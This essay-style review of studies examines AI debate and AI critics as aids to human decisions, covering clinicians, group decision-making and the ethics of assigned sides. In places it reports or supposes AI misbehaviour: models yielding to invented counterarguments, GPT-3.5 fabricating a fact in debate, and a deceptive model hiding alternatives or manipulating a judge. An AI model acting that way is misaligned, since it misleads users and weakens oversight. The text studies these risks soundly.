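A critic that responds only on request saves users from reading objections to answers they already have good reason to trust, but it depends on users knowing when they need it. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, some highly experienced clinicians said they consulted AI when they were still unsure after using their own judgement. One said, "I only use it for things that I'm not sure about."

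Suppose a clinician makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The clinician feels unsure about 200 decisions, including 60 of the wrong ones, and consults an AI critic only on those 200. A critic that exposes half of the mistakes it reviews would correct 30. Even a perfect critic could not correct the 40 mistakes that the clinician felt sure about, because it would not review them.

People may also choose critics who agree with them. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 40 people explore eight topics, such as whether abortion should be legal and whether humans should colonise space. For four topics, each person used a search engine that listed arguments for and against side by side. For the other four, they used a tool in which characters played by GPT-4 argued with one another, and they could choose, edit or replace the characters. An eye tracker recorded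 how long people looked at arguments that contradicted their own view.

The debates did not increase attention to opposing arguments. These received 52% of reading time in the debates and 54% with the search engine, after adjusting for the number of characters on each side. Opinions shifted slightly with both tools, with no significant difference between them. On average, people picked nearly one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who picked more opponents changed their opinions more, but they may have been more open-minded to begin with.

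The analysis of reading time left out sessions in which people looked at only one side. In the debate tool, this happened when users chose only characters from that side, so the comparison probably makes the debates look more balanced than they were. Shi, Liu and colleagues found a hint that debate helped people especially prone to confirmation bias, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Most of the questions were about values, so the experiment can't show whether anyone moved closer to the truth.

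A critic is also of little use if it backs down when the user objects. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes tests in which a model answers a medical case correctly and is then told it is wrong by one physician, three physicians who agree, or a hospital committee. In some versions, a physician supports the wrong answer with a plausible but invented argument. A debater with an assigned side has a reason to hold its position under such pressure, whereas a helpful assistant may agree.

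### Debating only the disagreements

Starting a debate when two AI systems disagree is more dependable than starting one when the user has doubts, because it also catches questions the user feels sure about. When the systems agree, the user gets their answer without a debate.

Suppose each system is right on 900 of 1,000 questions with two possible answers, and a person picks the right side in 70% of debates, which is about the accuracy Rahman and colleagues measured. The benefit then depends on how many mistakes the systems share.

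| Mistakes both systems make | Debates held | Wrong verdicts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unrelated errors) | 180 | 54 | 64 |
| 50 | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| 90 | 20 | 6 | 96 |

Accepting either system's answers would produce 100 errors, so the person makes fewer errors than either system in every row. This is easier than improving on a system that is right 90% of the time across all questions, because when two equally accurate systems disagree, each is right half of the time, and the person only has to do better than a coin toss.

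The advantage disappears if one system is much better. Suppose the systems answer 1,000 questions, are right on 95% and 85% of them, and share 40 mistakes. They disagree on 120 questions, and the better system is right on 110 of those, or about 92%. A person who is right in 70% of debates would do better to accept that system's answer.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes a system of this kind for checking expert-level answers. Two models each solve a problem, then debate if they disagree with each other or with an expert's proposed answer. A third model gives the verdict. The company reports that the system caught 82% of wrong answers on its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. It also reports that the system's rate of wrongly flagging correct answers was 29 percentage points higher on average. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, these rates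 would mean catching 59 more errors and flagging about 260 more correct answers. That may be acceptable for a company that can discard or recheck doubtful data, but it would be exhausting for someone who had to investigate every warning.

The company also used the system to give experts feedback while they worked. A model summarised the debate's output as hints about possible mistakes, without revealing the answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with the hints, but 87% of those, or about 13% of all the experts, changed a wrong answer to the right one.

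These are the company's claims about its own product. It reports no comparison group of experts who worked without the hints, so some of the 13 might have found their mistakes anyway. The experts also read a summary instead of the debate itself, which makes the figures weak evidence of how well people judge debates.

### Acting only on confident verdicts

In the fourth form of help, users read every debate but follow their own verdict only if they feel sure enough. The table applies this rule to 1,000 cases, using the pooled human verdicts from Carro and colleagues. Overall, 61.3% of those verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, which made up 27.6% of the total.

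| Confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85 | 276 | 207 | 69 |
| Below 85 | 724 | 406 | 318 |
| All | 1,000 | 613 | 387 |

The rule settles 276 cases and gets 69 of them wrong. The other 724 still need a decision, and the judges' verdicts on those are only 56% accurate. The threshold separates the more reliable verdicts from the rest without making anyone more accurate. Its value depends on what happens to the remaining cases.

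| What happens to the other 724 cases | Wrong decisions in all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 431 |
| Follow the judge's verdict anyway | 387 |
| Accept the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time | 214 |
| Ask a specialist who is right 90% of the time | 141 |

The last two rows assume that the model and the specialist are equally accurate on easy and hard cases. If the specialist decided all 1,000 cases, there would be 100 errors. The threshold therefore spares the specialist 276 cases but adds about 41 errors. Always accepting the model's answer would produce 200 errors, fewer than the 214 in the table, because the model is more accurate than even the confident judges. The commercial models in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right at least 84% of the time when they had no assigned belief and did not debate. Someone who could consult one of them would therefore have had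 no reason to prefer a confident human verdict, unless they suspected that the model was lying.

Whether to act on a confident verdict also depends on what a mistake costs. If the verdict has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, acting on it makes sense only if referring the case would cost more than a quarter as much as a mistake. If a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a specialist who is always right charges £100, the user should refer every case, because acting on the verdict would lose £250 on average.

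Reading the debates also takes time. Each debate could run to 600 words, which takes about three minutes to read at 200 words a minute. At that length, a person would spend 50 hours reading 1,000 debates, or about 11 minutes for each case settled.

The 75% figure is also imprecise. The experiments that supplied the verdicts had about 220 participants, so the figure is based on roughly 60 verdicts, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 63% to 84%. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 increased accuracy by only one percentage point, so an even stricter rule might settle fewer cases without making the verdicts much more accurate.

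### An AI dissenter in a group

Groups make many important decisions, and they can go wrong by agreeing too soon. A devil's advocate argues against the emerging choice so that the group considers alternatives. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that did this as one of its tasks.

Researchers asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each group had ten facts about each candidate, such as whether the person's publications were average, good or exceptional. All three members saw four of these facts, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but another candidate looked better from the facts each member could see, so the group could find the best one only by sharing what its members knew.

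In two thirds of the groups, an AI system read the chat and could send three kinds of message: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument for considering another candidate. It sent the argument when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. The system had no access to the candidates' ratings or to the identity of the best candidate.

Without the AI system, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), both when it addressed the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. The improvement was significant (p = 0.022), but Córdova and colleagues did not test the three kinds of message separately. Nearly everyone received a summary and most people saw an opposing argument, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed.

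A group also counted as successful only if it chose unanimously, and groups with the AI system were much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter to join a correct majority, although a devil's advocate is meant to challenge the majority. The same pressure could unite a group behind a wrong answer.

An AI dissenter may be most welcome when a junior member of a group is reluctant to contradict senior ones. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said the AI system had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But another doubted it was worth the effort if the group would make the same decision anyway.

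*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of helping a junior group member who disagrees with the majority. In one, GPT-4o made its own arguments against the majority. In the other, the junior member could also send it private messages, which it presented as its own points to keep the sender anonymous. GPT-4o's own arguments improved the atmosphere, but passing on messages often left people feeling less safe and less satisfied, even though the sender was anonymous.

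### Few trials with professionals

These experiments mostly involved students or people recruited online. Professionals know more about their subject, have less time and are responsible for the results of their decisions. Recent medical trials study professionals, but they generally test a single AI adviser rather than a debate.

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 American physicians worked on difficult cases under three conditions. They performed better when they could chat with GPT-5.4, or use any tool they liked, than when they had only conventional resources. Physicians who never opened the AI tools offered to them did much worse than those who did. Because the physicians chose whether to use the tools, other differences between them may explain part of that gap.

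The wider evidence is less favourable. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports mixed evidence that AI support improves diagnosis. In one randomised trial, GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 healthcare providers. In 102,059 online consultations, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI system's list 84.2% of the time, but they could see the list when they chose, so their agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

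Some trials address questions that would matter for debate too. *From Tool to Teammate* compares giving 70 physicians the AI system's opinion first with giving it as a second opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* uses simulated patients to check whether physicians adopt the AI system's wrong suggestions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares the treatments that critical care physicians chose with those they would have chosen if they had always followed the AI system. Researchers could extend any of these designs by adding a second system that argues against the first.

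There is therefore very little evidence about professionals who use debate. The experiments with legal questions and computer code described earlier don't add any, because they tested people without training in those fields. A lawyer or programmer might notice a bad argument sooner, or might trust their own first impression too much to read the other side. Rahman and colleagues also caution that debates in real use may produce different results from their controlled experiment.

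### May an AI system argue for a falsehood?

In training, a debater that defends a wrong answer can mislead only the judge. If a patient reads a debate about whether to have an operation, the same debater might talk them out of a treatment they need. Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment suggests this risk is real, since people rejected more of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts when they read its arguments for both sides.

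Whoever sets up the debate usually does not know which answer is false, so they assign sides without knowing which debater will have to argue for it. This makes the practice easier to defend, but a debater may still know or strongly suspect that its own side is wrong. Telling users that the sides were assigned helps only partly, because they still can't tell which debater to distrust and may discount both.

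Brown-Cohen and Kenton's comparison with a defence attorney offers one justification for having an AI argue an assigned side. The court relies on the other side to expose weaknesses in the lawyer's case, and everyone understands that the lawyer's closing speech is part of the job and not a personal opinion. Defenders of debate can argue that an AI debater with an openly assigned side deceives people no more than the lawyer does.

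The comparison with courts has limits. In England and the United States, lawyers may not knowingly make false statements of fact to the court, and witnesses who lie under oath can be punished. A lawyer could choose the facts that suit the client, but could not invent a third place for Joe Torre as GPT-3.5 did. An accused person also has a right to a defence, which is a reason to argue their side that doesn't apply to a false answer. Criminal courts deliberately accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. A patient choosing between two treatments has no similar reason to favour one of them.

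Debaters could follow the lawyers' rule and defend an assigned answer without making up evidence. This would make false answers harder to defend, which is a drawback for researchers who need a skilled liar to test a protocol, but an advantage for someone making a decision. That person wants to know whether there is a strong case against an answer, and even a weak case is informative if the debater has really tried.

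A more cautious alternative is to let AI systems argue only for answers they rate as likely to be correct. This suits questions with several reasonable options, since none of the options has to be false. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes a system that sets out possible treatments for a physician to compare. It also lists the questions to resolve before choosing one and what to do if conditions change. The study did not compare physicians who used the system with the panel of specialists that would normally discuss such cases.

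The alternative works less well when there is one right answer and the model is confidently wrong. Suppose debaters may argue only for answers they think are at least 10% likely. If a model is 97% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions and its confidence is accurate, about 30 of the answers will be wrong and no debater will argue against them. A deceptive model could also claim to find every other answer unlikely. Users who accept whatever it says would have no protection, as in Sudhir and colleagues' example of a judge who always agrees.

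Letting users question the model may not make up for the lack of an opposing debater. In a small experiment on school mathematics problems, Sudhir and colleagues found that a lone consultant who could talk with the judge gained less from telling the truth than if the judge had given its opinion without help. They suspect the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, but the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and people may be harder to fool.

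An AI critic could also say that it believes an answer is right, then give the best evidence against it. This avoids pretence and still gives the user something to check. But users may simply follow the stated opinion, as people did when Jain and colleagues showed them an AI system's wrong verdict. Such a critic might also put little effort into a case it didn't believe. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* cites earlier research on human groups in which assigned dissent encouraged discussion but lacked authenticity. A critic that states its view would be sincere, but none of the experiments with people described here compared one with a debater assigned to the other side.
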